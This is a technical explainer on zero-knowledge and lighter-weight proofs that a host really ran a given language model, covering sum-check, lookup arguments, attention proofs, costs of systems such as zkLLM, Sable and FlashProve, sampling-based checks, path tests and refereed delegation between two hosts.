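The most direct way to prove a matrix product is to write one constraint for each multiplication. *NanoZK* does this, and needs about 8.4 million multiplications for a single attention block (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) on a text of only 128 tokens. Wang replaces the whole product with one equation in a variable z. In the small example, the entries of Z become the coefficients of a polynomial, and the equation is

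4 + 13z + 6z² + 15z³ = 2(1 + 4z) + (1 + 3z²)(2 + 5z).

The right-hand side uses only entries of W and X. If Z is the true product, the two sides agree for every z. If it isn't, they are different polynomials of degree at most 3, so they agree for at most three values of z, and a random z will almost certainly expose the error. Nearly every modern proof of inference relies on this property of polynomials.

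### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check lets a client verify a long sum without adding it up. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented it in 1990, and both zkLLM and Sable use it for matrix products. It needs a different polynomial encoding. Number the rows and columns of Z from 0, and let

Z̃(a, b) = 4(1 − a)(1 − b) + 13(1 − a)b + 6a(1 − b) + 15ab.

When a and b are 0 or 1, this gives the entries of Z, so Z̃(0, 1) = 13. It also has a value for every other a and b in the field, and changing one entry of Z changes almost all of these values. Cryptographers call Z̃ the multilinear extension of Z. With W̃ and X̃ built in the same way, Sun and colleagues write the rule for multiplying matrices as

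Z̃(u, v) = Σ W̃(u, k) X̃(k, v),

where k takes the values 0 and 1 in the example. If Z is the true product, this holds for all u and v. If it isn't, it fails for nearly all of them.

The client draws u and v at random. Small numbers keep the arithmetic readable, so let u = 2 and v = 3. The client knows Z and computes Z̃(2, 3) = 35. The host must now prove that the two terms on the right add up to 35. It replaces k by a variable t and sends the polynomial

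g(t) = W̃(2, t) X̃(t, 3) = 7t² + 68t − 20.

The client checks that g(0) + g(1) = −20 + 55 = 35. A cheating host could have invented a polynomial with the right sum, so the client also draws a random value for t, say 4, and computes g(4) = 364. The client must then check that W̃(2, 4) X̃(4, 3) = 364. It knows X and computes X̃(4, 3) = 14. The host then proves, against its commitment to the weights, that W̃(2, 4) = 26. Since 26 × 14 = 364, the client accepts.

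Suppose the host had changed the 13 in Z to 14. The client would have computed Z̃(2, 3) = 32. The true g adds up to 35, so the host would have needed a different polynomial, such as 7t² + 65t − 20. This one adds up to 32, but its value at t = 4 is 352, while the committed weights give 364. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at t = 0. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at no more than two points, so the host passes this round with probability at most 2/p.

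In a real layer, each entry of Z might be a sum of 4,096 products. Since 4,096 = 2¹², the host writes k as 12 binary digits, and the protocol has 12 rounds, one for each digit. In every round:

1. The host treats the current digit as a variable t, adds up the terms for all combinations of the remaining digits, and sends the result as a polynomial in t.
2. The client checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the number carried over from the round before.
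3. The client draws a random value for t, and the polynomial's value there becomes the number for the next round.

Each round halves the number of terms, until a single product of one value of W̃ and one value of X̃ is left. A polynomial of degree 2 takes three numbers to describe, so the client receives 36 numbers in all. For n rounds of degree d in a field F, Solberg gives the probability that a false sum gets through as at most

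nd/|F| = (12 × 2)/|F| = 24/|F|.

The random choice of u and v adds a similar term. In zkLLM's field, the bound is below 2⁻²⁴⁹. With Sable's prime, it would be about one in 89 million, which is too high when a host can try many forgeries. Sable therefore keeps the model's values in the small field but draws the random numbers from an extension of it with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

The host's extra work for this part of the proof is also modest. Sun and colleagues point out that it grows with the number of entries in the two matrices, so for large matrices it is less than the work of multiplying them.

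### Opening the commitment without giving away the weights

The last step of the example needs a polynomial commitment, which the host can open at one point to prove that W̃(2, 4) = 26 without sending W. Sun and colleagues use Hyrax, whose security relies on the standard assumption that the discrete logarithm problem is hard. Solberg uses hash functions instead. Sable encodes each column of weights into a codeword twice as long and hashes the result. The codewords for any two different columns differ in more than half of their positions, so checking 153 random positions later is enough for the client to catch a host that uses other weights.

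Sum-check on its own does not hide the weights. In the example, the client knows that X̃(t, 3) = 10 + t, so it can divide g(t) by this and recover W̃(2, t) = 7t − 2. That gives two equations for the four entries of W. A second proof with a different u gives two more, and then the client can solve for all four weights.

A zero-knowledge version of sum-check prevents this. The host commits to a random polynomial, adds a multiple of it to the real one, and runs the protocol on the total, so the client sees only masked values. Sun and colleagues combine such a version with commitments that hide their contents, so the lender could use their approach. Sable has no such protection yet, and its inspections of the code also reveal parts of the weights. Solberg calculates that a client could reconstruct the entire model after about 19,000 proofs, and intends the current system only for open models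 such as the reseller's.

### Lookup arguments

Between the matrix products, a network applies activation functions to individual numbers. The simplest is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Newer functions such as SiLU and GELU are smooth curves that involve exponentials. None of these can be written as a short formula using only addition and multiplication, so proof systems usually list the permitted input-output pairs in a public table and prove that every pair in the trace appears in that table.

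For ReLU on the integers from −2 to 2, the table is (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2). Suppose the trace contains (−1, 0) once and (2, 2) twice. The client first draws a random α and turns each pair (x, y) into the single number x + αy. With α = 10, the table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11, 22, and the trace becomes −1, 22, 22. The host declares how often it used each row, and the two parties compare

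1/(β − 1) + 1/(β + 22) + 1/(β + 22) with 1/(β − 1) + 2/(β + 22)

at another random number β. The left side has one fraction for each entry in the trace. The right side has one for each table row that the host used, multiplied by the number of uses. If the host had slipped in the false pair (−1, 1), the left side would contain 1/(β + 9), which no set of counts for the table's rows could match except at a few unlucky values of β.

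In a real model both sums are long, so the host proves them with sum-check. Sun and colleagues chose this form of lookup argument, which they call tlookup, because a graphics processor can process all the fractions in parallel. Many earlier lookup arguments had to process their entries in sequence.

The argument fails if the trace is too long for the field. If the host repeats a forbidden value exactly p times, its p identical fractions add up to zero, because p is zero in the field. Solberg's run on 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times the size of the field, so Sable splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰ and keeps a separate set of counts for each.

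Table size is also a problem, since a 32-bit input would need a table of over four billion rows. Sun and colleagues handle ReLU by rescaling first, so that one table covers the rounded value and another covers the remainder. Each table has 2¹⁶ rows, for a total of about 131,000. Peng and colleagues describe a method that goes further and splits large inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits.

### Attention in two designs

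Attention is the step that lets a token's meaning depend on the tokens before it. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and its own, turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of each query, the calculation is

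softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

Sum-check deals with the two matrix products. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, z₂, … in one row into shares exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Each share depends on every score in the row, and no table could list all possible rows.

Sun and colleagues avoid the division by subtracting a number ẑ from every score in the row. If ẑ is the logarithm of Σ exp(zⱼ), then exp(zᵢ − ẑ) is the right share. The host computes ẑ, and the client checks that the shares in the row add up to 1 instead of checking that calculation directly. A wrong ẑ would multiply every share by the same factor and change the total.

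That leaves exponentials of single numbers, but they are too large for one table. zkLLM splits each number into digits and uses the rule that the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. For example,

exp(−3.7) = exp(−3) × exp(−0.7) ≈ 0.0498 × 0.4966 ≈ 0.0247,

so two tables with ten rows each can replace one with a hundred. The real system uses five digits with 65,536 possible values each, where a single table would need 2⁸⁰ rows. The three lowest digits hardly affect the result, so the system checks only that they are in range and treats their exponentials as 1. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proposal for proving a language model's training, also splits the exponential into digits.

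Because of rounding, the shares rarely add up to exactly 1, so zkLLM accepts small deviations. Sun and colleagues put the total error at about 0.01, comparable to the rounding error of half precision. But this tolerance lets more than one value of ẑ pass the check, which gives the host some freedom in the result. Solberg criticises zkLLM for approximating such functions without fixing the exact integer result.

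Sable's attention does not give the host this freedom, because each step has a fixed rounding rule and only one result satisfies the constraints. The host finds the highest score M in each row. For each score z, it looks up M − z in a table that gives exp(−(M − z)), scaled and rounded to an integer from 0 to 1,024. It weights the values by these integers, adds up the weighted values, and multiplies the total by the reciprocal of the integers' sum, which it looks up in another table.

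The host also has to prove that M is the highest score. It names the token whose key produced M, and a lookup confirms that this key is in the trace, so M is a real score from the row. If some score z were higher than M, then M − z would be negative, and its lookup would fail because the exponential table has no entries for negative inputs. The proof therefore doesn't need a separate comparison for each score.

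### Joining the layers

In the worked example, the client knew both X and Z, but inside a real network it knows neither, because each layer's input is the previous layer's output. Sun and colleagues therefore build the proof backwards, from the answer to the prompt. The client starts from the output it received. Sum-check on the last layer leaves one value of W̃, which the host proves against the commitment, and one value of X̃, which the client cannot compute. The value of X̃ becomes the claim to prove about the previous layer. After the first layer, the remaining claim is about the prompt, so the client can check it directly.

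Some results feed into two later steps, so the client has two claims about the same polynomial at different points. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a protocol for a modified kind of language model, combines the two claims using a random factor and reduces them to one claim with sum-check. If either original claim is false, the combined claim is still true with a probability of at most 1/p.

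The host computes the model's layers in order but proves them in reverse, so it would need to keep the whole trace until the end. For a long text, the trace does not fit in memory. Sable therefore runs the model twice. On the first pass, it commits to each layer's values and stores only the data that passes between layers. On the second, it works back from the answer and recomputes each layer's values as it needs them.

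Wang instead cuts the network into small pieces, each with its own proof. To confirm that each piece's input matches the previous piece's output, the system represents both as polynomials and compares their values at a random point. It also checks the weights in each piece against published hashes. The host then merges the proofs in pairs until only one is left, replacing each pair with a single proof that both would pass their checks. The final proof is the same size regardless of how many layers the model has.

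### Removing the conversation

In the protocol described so far, the client has to reply to every message from the host with fresh random numbers. This would require many exchanges for each model output, and the record would not convince anyone else, since the client and host could have agreed on the numbers in advance.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the client's random numbers with the output of a hash function. The host feeds every message it has produced so far into the function and uses the result as the next random number. In the opening example, r would be the hash of W's commitment, X and Z. A host that changed Z to suit a particular r would get a different r. Once the proof is finished, the client or anyone else can recompute the hashes and run the same checks as before, at any time.

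The order of the messages matters as much as it did in the conversation. The hash that produces a random number must include everything the number is meant to test. Sable begins with the commitment to the weights, the model's constants, and hashes of the prompt and the answer. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* fixes each sum-check polynomial before computing the hash used to test it. It also does not allow host-chosen retries, which could give the host several chances to get a convenient number.

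A host can still test forgeries in private, where no client sees the failures. If a forgery had one chance in 2³¹ of passing and the host could test a million variations per second, it would expect to succeed in about 36 minutes. The error has to be small enough to withstand such attempts. Solberg puts the error of Sable at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, including the effect of a small computing puzzle that the host must solve each time. Even a host that made 2⁶⁰ attempts would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴³. This calculation treats the hash function's outputs as truly random, a standard assumption that nobody has proved for a real hash function.

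### The model that the proof is about

A client that accepts the proof knows that the answer is the output of the committed integer model. The proof does not cover the floating-point model that the developer released, which can give a different answer.

The difference can be very small. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts a text. For Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, the conversion raised perplexity from 6.520 to 6.528. The largest increase among the eight models they tested was 0.09.

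Sable's smaller integers reduce accuracy more. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had a perplexity 8.3% above that of the 16-bit floating-point version, and the two versions had the same most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. Solberg attributes about a third of the perplexity gap to the 8-bit queries and keys. For a newer Qwen model, dividing precision better between queries and keys removed 53% of the gap without making the proof larger. Solberg also reports that with FlashProve, an Anthropic system that proves a version of Llama 4, the most probable token differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

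Fewer matching tokens do not necessarily mean worse answers, since a model often has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a broad test of knowledge and a set of school mathematics problems. But the host has to serve the integer model itself, because it cannot serve the floating-point model and then prove the answer with the integer one. If the two models disagreed independently at 13.7% of positions, only about 5% of replies would match for the first 20 tokens. The true share is probably higher, because a model's own text is more predictable than an encyclopaedia, but most long replies would still differ somewhere.

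Song claims to avoid this with *FlashProve-Next*, which is meant to prove answers from a model in its usual floating-point formats without changing how the host serves it. According to its summary, calibration on five models produced no false rejections. This suggests that the check uses a measured tolerance, which would leave a host some room to deviate. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the summary lists part of the zero-knowledge argument as still open.

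For the integer systems, people who test a model on behalf of the reseller's clients should test the integer version, because accuracy figures for the developer's original release only approximate its accuracy. Someone also has to confirm that the integer weights came from that release. Solberg publishes the conversion program, so anyone can run it on the open weights and compare the commitment. However, the program uses floating-point arithmetic and can occasionally round a weight differently on different hardware. A single such difference changes the commitment, even if both people converted the same model honestly.

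## What does a proof cost, and for which models is it practical?

A client can check a proof in seconds on an ordinary processor, but producing the proof takes the host tens of times as much computing as producing the answer. With the fastest systems of 2026, a proof costs a few cents for an answer from a medium-sized language model. A lender could easily pay this for every loan decision, but a chat service that answers millions of questions a day would multiply its computing bill by proving every answer.

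### Time, size and checking

Solberg measured Sable's costs on a single graphics processor (GPU), an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. Proving Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 4,096-token text took 92.5 seconds, 50 times as long as running the same integer model on it. The host needed 37 GiB of the GPU's memory and 101 GiB of ordinary memory. The proof was 141 MB, thousands of times larger than the text, and one processor core checked it in 19 seconds.

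The proof is slow because of the work the host does on each value in the trace it commits to. With sum-check, the host does not have to prove the model's multiplications, about 32 billion per token, one by one. The trace has only about 20 million values per token, but each takes far more work than a multiplication. The host encodes and hashes it, carries it through many rounds of sum-check with numbers from a much larger field, and often looks it up in a table.

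The client avoids nearly all of this work because its random tests use only a small part of the data. When Solberg increased the text to 16,384 tokens, proving took 4.3 times as long, but checking only about twice as long. Most of the 19 seconds comes from running the checking program in Python, which is slow for this purpose. Solberg expects a fully compiled version to take a few seconds.

A host can shrink a proof by spending more time on proving. It generates a second, smaller proof that shows the first would pass the client's checks, and sends that instead. Wang's system does this, but Sable can't yet. Solberg estimates that the hashing part of the second proof would add about 6% to the proving time, but has not built the part that covers the client's arithmetic.

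### From image classifiers to large language models

SafetyNets (2017) checked small neural networks whose weights the client already had. zkCNN (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) used sum-check to prove the outputs of image classifiers. Song reports that ZKML (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) took about an hour on 128 virtual processors to prove a small version of GPT-2, an early language model. zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a slightly larger version in 22 seconds on 16 processor cores.

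Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, is the most recent large system that hides its weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main figures, and Solberg adds details of what each proof covers. The table's rows for ZKML, zkLLM and zkGPT come from comparisons by Song and Solberg, which give no proof sizes or checking times for these systems.

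| System | Model and amount proved | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, 2022 | MobileNet v2, one image | Large cloud machine | 41 min | 6 kB | 10 s | Yes |
| ZKML, 2024 | GPT-2, 81 million weights | 128 virtual processors | 61 min | – | – | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 13 min | – | – | Yes |
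| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million weights, text length not stated | 16 processor cores | 22 s | – | – | Yes |
| ZK-DeepSeek, 2025 | One matrix product from DeepSeek-V3 | Workstation processor | 57 h | 32–36 kB | 0.3 s | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU | 223 s | 19 MB per text | 21 s on one thread | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
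| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 398 s | 362 MB | 40 s | No |

These times are hard to compare because the proofs cover different things. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second, but nearly all of them are input. By default, each proof takes 1,024 tokens as input and checks only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but the test is looser than whether the model would have picked that token. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply and the rule for stopping. In Solberg's timed runs, though, the model generated only the last 16 tokens, and the rest was prompt. The split between prompt and reply hardly affects the proving time, which depends on the total length.

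Solberg divides each proving time by the number of weights and the number of tokens to make the systems easier to compare. zkLLM took 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight per token, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on Qwen2.5-32B. Sable is faster partly because it uses a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores and doesn't hide the weights. FlashProve hides the weights and still takes 0.56 picoseconds, so most of the progress since 2024 appears to come from better methods.

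FlashProve's figure counts only the weights that a token uses. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many specialised parts of which each token uses only a few. It has 400 billion weights, but a token uses only about 17 billion. This reduces the host's work, but not in proportion, because the host still has to prove the attention steps and handle the commitment to all the weights. Sable needed 84.7 seconds for a mixture of experts that uses about a tenth of its 30.5 billion weights per token, and 121.8 seconds for an ordinary model of similar total size.

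The overhead factor depends on what the proof is compared with. Compared with ordinary serving software running an 8-bit version of the model, Sable takes about 90 times as long, not 50. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve uses 72 times as much GPU time on average and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Solberg also reports a factor of only 17 for the mixture of experts, mainly because Sable's own serving software generates text slowly with that model. Compared with the time to read the prompt alone, the factor is 41.

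### What ZK-DeepSeek measured

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, more than any other model in the table. Wang converted the model to integers, which expanded it from 680 GB to 2.5 TB, and designed a proof for each type of component. Wang published times for eight separate components, each on an input of 24 rows, but not for a whole layer, a token or a prompt.

The 57 hours in the table cover one multiplication, of those 24 rows by a matrix of 3.7 million weights. The attention step of a single layer has eleven matrix products. Wang concludes that verifiable AI is "already within reach" and expects a GPU version to be faster by several orders of magnitude. The measurements show that the individual proofs work and stay small, but not that anyone has proved an answer from DeepSeek-V3.

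The part of the proof that covers the weight matrix took about 95% of the 57 hours, and Wang proposes to reuse it for later inputs. However, this part depends on z, the random number at which the system compares the two sides of the equation. A host that reuses this part knows z in advance and could construct a false product that passes, as with Freivalds' test. Wang does not explain how the system would prevent this.

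*NanoZK*'s headline result for GPT-2 is an extrapolation. The paper gives times for a full block, the repeating unit of a language model, only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, and GPT-2 is six times as wide.

### Proving every answer or one in a hundred

Suppose a reseller serves a million answers a day from Qwen2.5-32B, with prompts and replies as long as those in Solberg's test. A GPU of this kind rents for $2.50 an hour, so one proof costs 6.4 cents. The totals below are based on Solberg's timings for single requests.

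| Service | GPUs busy all day | Cost per day | New proof data per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit model, no proofs | 12 | $740 | None |
| Integer model, no proofs | 22 | $1,290 | None |
| Integer model, 1% of answers proved | 32 | $1,930 | 1.4 TB |
| Integer model, every answer proved | 1,092 | $65,500 | 141 TB |

A real service would handle many requests at once, which would reduce the computing time needed to serve each one. But the comparison shows an overhead that the proving time doesn't include. The reseller doesn't know which answers it will have to prove, so it has to serve all of them from the integer model, which is slower here than the ordinary 8-bit one. Using the integer model adds nearly as much computing time as proving 1% of the answers.

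Random selection works well against a host that cheats often. If each answer has a 1% chance of selection, the probability that none of m false answers is selected is 0.99ᵐ, which is 37% for 100 false answers and 1% for 460. A reseller that served a million answers a day and used a cheaper model for one in a hundred would send out 10,000 false answers a day and would almost certainly be caught.

A modest penalty is enough to deter a host that cheats only to save money. In this example, computing an answer costs about 0.13 cents, so a host can't save more than that by faking it. With a 1% chance of being caught, cheating stops paying once the penalty exceeds 13 cents for each fake answer detected.

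But a host that gains a lot from one false answer has a 99% chance of not being caught. The lender's applicant needs a proof of the decision on their own application, and it helps them little to learn that the lender passed a check on someone else's.

The host must also commit to its answers before it learns which ones it has to prove, and someone else must choose those at random. A missing proof must count as a failed one, since otherwise the host could blame a technical fault whenever a false answer was chosen.

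### Proving later, in batches or in part

A host can return the answer immediately and send the proof later, when it has spare capacity. The delay doesn't weaken the proof, but the client may act on the answer before the proof arrives. That may be acceptable if a failed proof leads to a refund, but it's a poor arrangement for irreversible payments.

Delaying the proof can also create a storage problem. Sable's integer model gives the same values whenever it runs, so the host can keep the text and the random seed and recompute the trace later. A floating-point model may not reproduce its trace exactly. In *FlashProve-Next*, which proves answers from ordinary floating-point models, the host therefore records and commits to values while it serves the answer. In Song's tests with a model of four billion weights, recording reduced the service's throughput by 1% to 13%. One test on a larger model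 originally required the host to store 25.9 GiB of data, which a later design reduced to 135 MiB.

Batching makes each proof cheaper without leaving any answer unchecked. Solberg proved four texts of 4,096 tokens together in 253 seconds, which cut the price from 6.4 to 4.4 cents per text. A batch of eight did not fit in the GPU's memory. Because Sable does not hide its inputs, everyone who checks a batch can learn the other clients' prompts. FlashProve adds zero knowledge, but Song notes that its machine-checked proofs cover that property only for single requests, not yet for batches.

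The third option is to prove randomly chosen parts of the computation. If half the computation is false, 105 random samples all miss the false half with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a host that made 2⁶⁴ attempts in private would succeed with probability at most 2⁻⁴¹. Song takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. If an outside source supplies the randomness after the host has committed, the host has fewer chances to retry, and 153 samples are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

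These numbers hold only for cheating above the chosen threshold. At Song's default threshold of one half, a host could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song argues that common ways to save money far exceed the default threshold. Swapping the model, for example, makes nearly all the computation wrong, and in a test of quantization, 68% of the computational work fell outside the permitted error. But changing a loan offer from 5% to 9% may require altering only one token, and Song explicitly excludes such small edits from the guarantee.

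Sampling has also not made these proofs fast yet. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, Song's prover took about 570 seconds to prove 153 samples from a reply, roughly 103 times the 5.5 seconds the model took to generate it. That ratio is worse than Sable's for a full proof, though Song's system also hides the weights and checks the floating-point model. To limit the total proving time, Song proposes to prove only 1% of replies, which leaves the other 99% unchecked, along with the unsampled parts of the replies it does prove.

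Lim and Yong's *Seal, then sample* (2026) handles a larger model by proving only some of its blocks. According to Song, it proved 5 of the 163 blocks of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights in 21 minutes, without hiding the weights. Only three of the five blocks were chosen at random. Those three would have about an 88% chance of exposing a host that falsified half the blocks, but only about a 2% chance of exposing one that falsified a single block.

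### Where proofs are practical now

Small models with secret weights are the easiest case. If Qu and colleagues can prove an output of a model with 124 million weights in 22 seconds without revealing the weights, a proof for a credit model with a few thousand weights should take much less time. A lender could prove every decision, and even a one-minute delay would hardly matter for a loan.

The reseller's client can get proofs for a model of about 32 billion weights if the texts are not too long and the client can accept a 141 MB download. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so proving time grows faster than the length of the text. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove a single text of 16,384 tokens, but 253 seconds when the same number of tokens is split into four texts. Proving a text of 32,000 tokens takes more memory than the GPU has. Conversations with AI agents, which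 use tools and work through many steps, soon reach such lengths. One of Song's test sessions had 18,506 tokens after 20 turns.

Large models with secret weights are the hardest case. FlashProve can handle 400 billion weights, but only in mixtures of experts and for texts of up to 1,024 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). It hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. Before serving anyone, the host needs 39 minutes to prepare a commitment, which lasts for about 16 million requests. Even so, FlashProve is a large advance on an earlier system, VerInf. By Anthropic's figure, which Infobae reports, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

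Some uses need so few proofs that a company could easily afford a few cents, or even a few dollars, for each one. Infobae lists several that Anthropic has in mind, such as letting an outside evaluator confirm that the model under test is the one the public gets, or showing that a particular model carried out a security review.

Customers of the large AI laboratories are unlikely to receive such proofs soon. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* cites a TechCrunch report that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

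Smaller companies are trying to build businesses on proofs. Lagrange promotes a framework called DeepProve, and Attestable announced $20 million in early funding in August 2026. Attestable reports proving speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second but, according to Infobae, has not published its code. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* adds that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results, measured on a single H100. Outsiders can't test Attestable's figures by running its code, as they can with Solberg's published program.

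## What do cheaper checks give up?

A client who can't get a full proof may still get a check that takes the host much less work. The host could open a few random parts of its computation for inspection. The client could hire a second host and settle any disagreement between the two, or have somebody re-run a sample of answers and allow for small numerical differences. The host could also run the model on a processor that reports which software it has loaded. These checks all save work by relying on an assumption that a full proof doesn't need, either about how the host would cheat or about who else is honest.

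### Opening random parts of the trace

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, by Pranay Anchuri and colleagues, keeps the commitments used in a full proof but drops the proof that every step is correct. The host commits to the weights in advance and to the execution trace for each answer. The client then asks to see a small random part of both.

The commitments use a Merkle tree. The host hashes every value, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it publishes. To reveal one value later, it sends the value and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, about 30 hashes for a billion values. The client can then recompute the top hash and check that it matches the published one.

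A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which passes on one number, its activation. The activation of neuron j is

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where the sum runs over the neurons in the previous layer that feed into j (its parents), the w are weights, and φ is the activation function. The path test checks this equation for one neuron in each layer:

1. The host sends its answer and the commitment to the trace.
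2. The client sends a random number, which fixes a path through the network.
3. The path starts at a random output neuron. The host opens this neuron's activation, the activations of all its parents, and the weights that connect them.
4. The client recomputes the activation and compares it with the opened value.
5. The random number picks one of the parents, and the host and client repeat steps 3 and 4 for that neuron. They continue until they reach the input, which the client compares with what it sent.

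Anchuri and colleagues found that checking isolated neurons from anywhere in the network doesn't work, though it would be simpler than checking a path. A substitute model's activations usually differed from the promised model's only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass even if the answer was wrong. An isolated check also has no link to anything the client knows, whereas a path connects the answer to the client's own input, so a host with a false answer must break at least one equation along the path.

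The test takes very little computation. For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds on the same machine. The client checked the result in 12 milliseconds. The opened values and weights came to about 3.4 MB, which is larger than zkLLM's proof but small enough to send with an answer.

Anchuri and colleagues compared pairs of similar models to find out if a substitute would leave a visibly different trace. They took the substitute's activations in one layer, applied the promised model's weights to them, and measured how far the result was from the promised model's own activation in the next layer. One pair was two versions of ResNet-18, a small image classifier. One version distinguished dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels, and both recognised dogs well. Across 176,100 random paths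 on dog images, the average distance along a path was never below 0.070. The other pair was the Llama-2-7B base model and the chat version its developer made from it. Their weights differed by only about 5%, but the average distance grew from 0.013 in the first of the 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last.

These distances show that the traces differ, but they don't measure what the client checks. The client compares the substitute's claimed activation with the value that the promised weights give for the same parents, and never sees the promised model's own activations. If two models differed only in their first layer, their activations could be far apart throughout the network, and every check after the first layer would still pass. Anchuri and colleagues do report that the test never failed when they compared models with very different behaviour, but they did not test quantized models, and they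 warn that a host could exploit the rounding errors of low-precision arithmetic.

The claimed guarantee is called other-model soundness. It covers a host that runs a different model and commits to the trace that model actually produced. Suppose two models with clearly different answers have similar traces with probability at most ε₁, and the path test accepts a clearly different trace with probability at most ε₂. The substitution then escapes detection with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂. Nobody has proved that either number is small for real networks, so the guarantee depends on experiments like those with ResNet-18 and Llama.

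A host that forges its trace has a much better chance of escaping detection. It can run the promised model, change one neuron's activation partway through, and compute everything after that from the changed value. Only one equation in the trace is then false. If the layer has N neurons, a random path passes through the changed one with probability 1/N. Llama-2-7B has layers of 4,096 neurons, so the client would have to check about 2,800 paths to have an even chance of catching the forgery. At 3.4 MB per path, that could mean almost 10 GB of data for one answer.

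Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge the 1/N limit and leave full protection for language models as an open problem. They tried several ways of forging a trace, and none reproduced the genuine activations. In 3.5 million path evaluations of one attack on Llama, the distance never fell below 0.37. But a forger only needs values that satisfy the equations on most paths, and these don't have to be the genuine activations.

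This forgery requires running the right model, so it would not save the reseller money, but it would help someone who wants to change a particular answer. The paper claims full protection for classifiers that can only answer yes or no, because a cheat can only flip the answer. But a lender that flipped a loan decision could still choose which neuron to falsify, so the 1/N limit seems to apply here too.

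The lender has another reason to avoid the test, because every check reveals weights from its credit model. If the model is a simple weighted sum, one path includes the entire formula. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path in zero knowledge, which should still take less computation than proving the whole model, but they have not built this. The client also has to send its random number live, because if a hash function supplied the number instead, the host could test forgeries in private.

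### Settling a dispute between two hosts

If two resellers of the same open model give different answers, the client knows that at least one is wrong but not which. A vote would require a third host and an honest majority. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum showed in 2013 that one honest host is enough, even if the client has far too little computing power to run the computation itself. In their method, refereed delegation, the client searches for the point where the two computations diverge.

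Suppose both hosts run a 1,024-step computation on the client's input and return different answers. The client asks each for a hash of everything it had computed by step 512. If the hashes match, the hosts diverged in the second half. Otherwise, they diverged in the first. The client then checks the midpoint of that half in the same way, and keeps halving until, after ten rounds, one step remains. Both hosts started that step with the same values but finished it with different ones. The client computes the step itself and rejects the host that got it wrong.

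The search works only if each hash covers all the earlier values. Otherwise, two traces could happen to agree at step 512 after disagreeing at step 300, and the search might end at a step whose inputs the hosts never agreed on. Anchuri and colleagues describe a version for neural networks in which every entry in the trace includes such a hash. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the length of the trace. By Solberg's count of about 20 million values per token, a text of 4,096 tokens produces some 80 billion values, and 37 rounds would be enough to find the first difference.

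*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, instead of a single neuron. A model has few enough operations that each host can send hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs at once. The client then finds the first operation on which the hosts disagree. If they disagree about its place in the model or its inputs, the client can usually settle this from the model's published structure and the earlier hashes. The client has to compute the output itself only if the hosts agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

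Refereed delegation can protect a single answer, because the client always gets the right one if either host is honest, however small the other host's change. This makes it much stronger than the path test against a targeted change, as long as the client sends that query to both hosts.

Comparing answers from two hosts gives no protection if both cheat. If they return the same false answer, no dispute arises. If they return different false answers, the client exposes one host and accepts the other's answer. Arun and colleagues note that the hosts need to be unlikely to collude or suffer the same fault, as they could if they rent machines in the same data centre. Two resellers that buy from the same supplier would in practice be one host.

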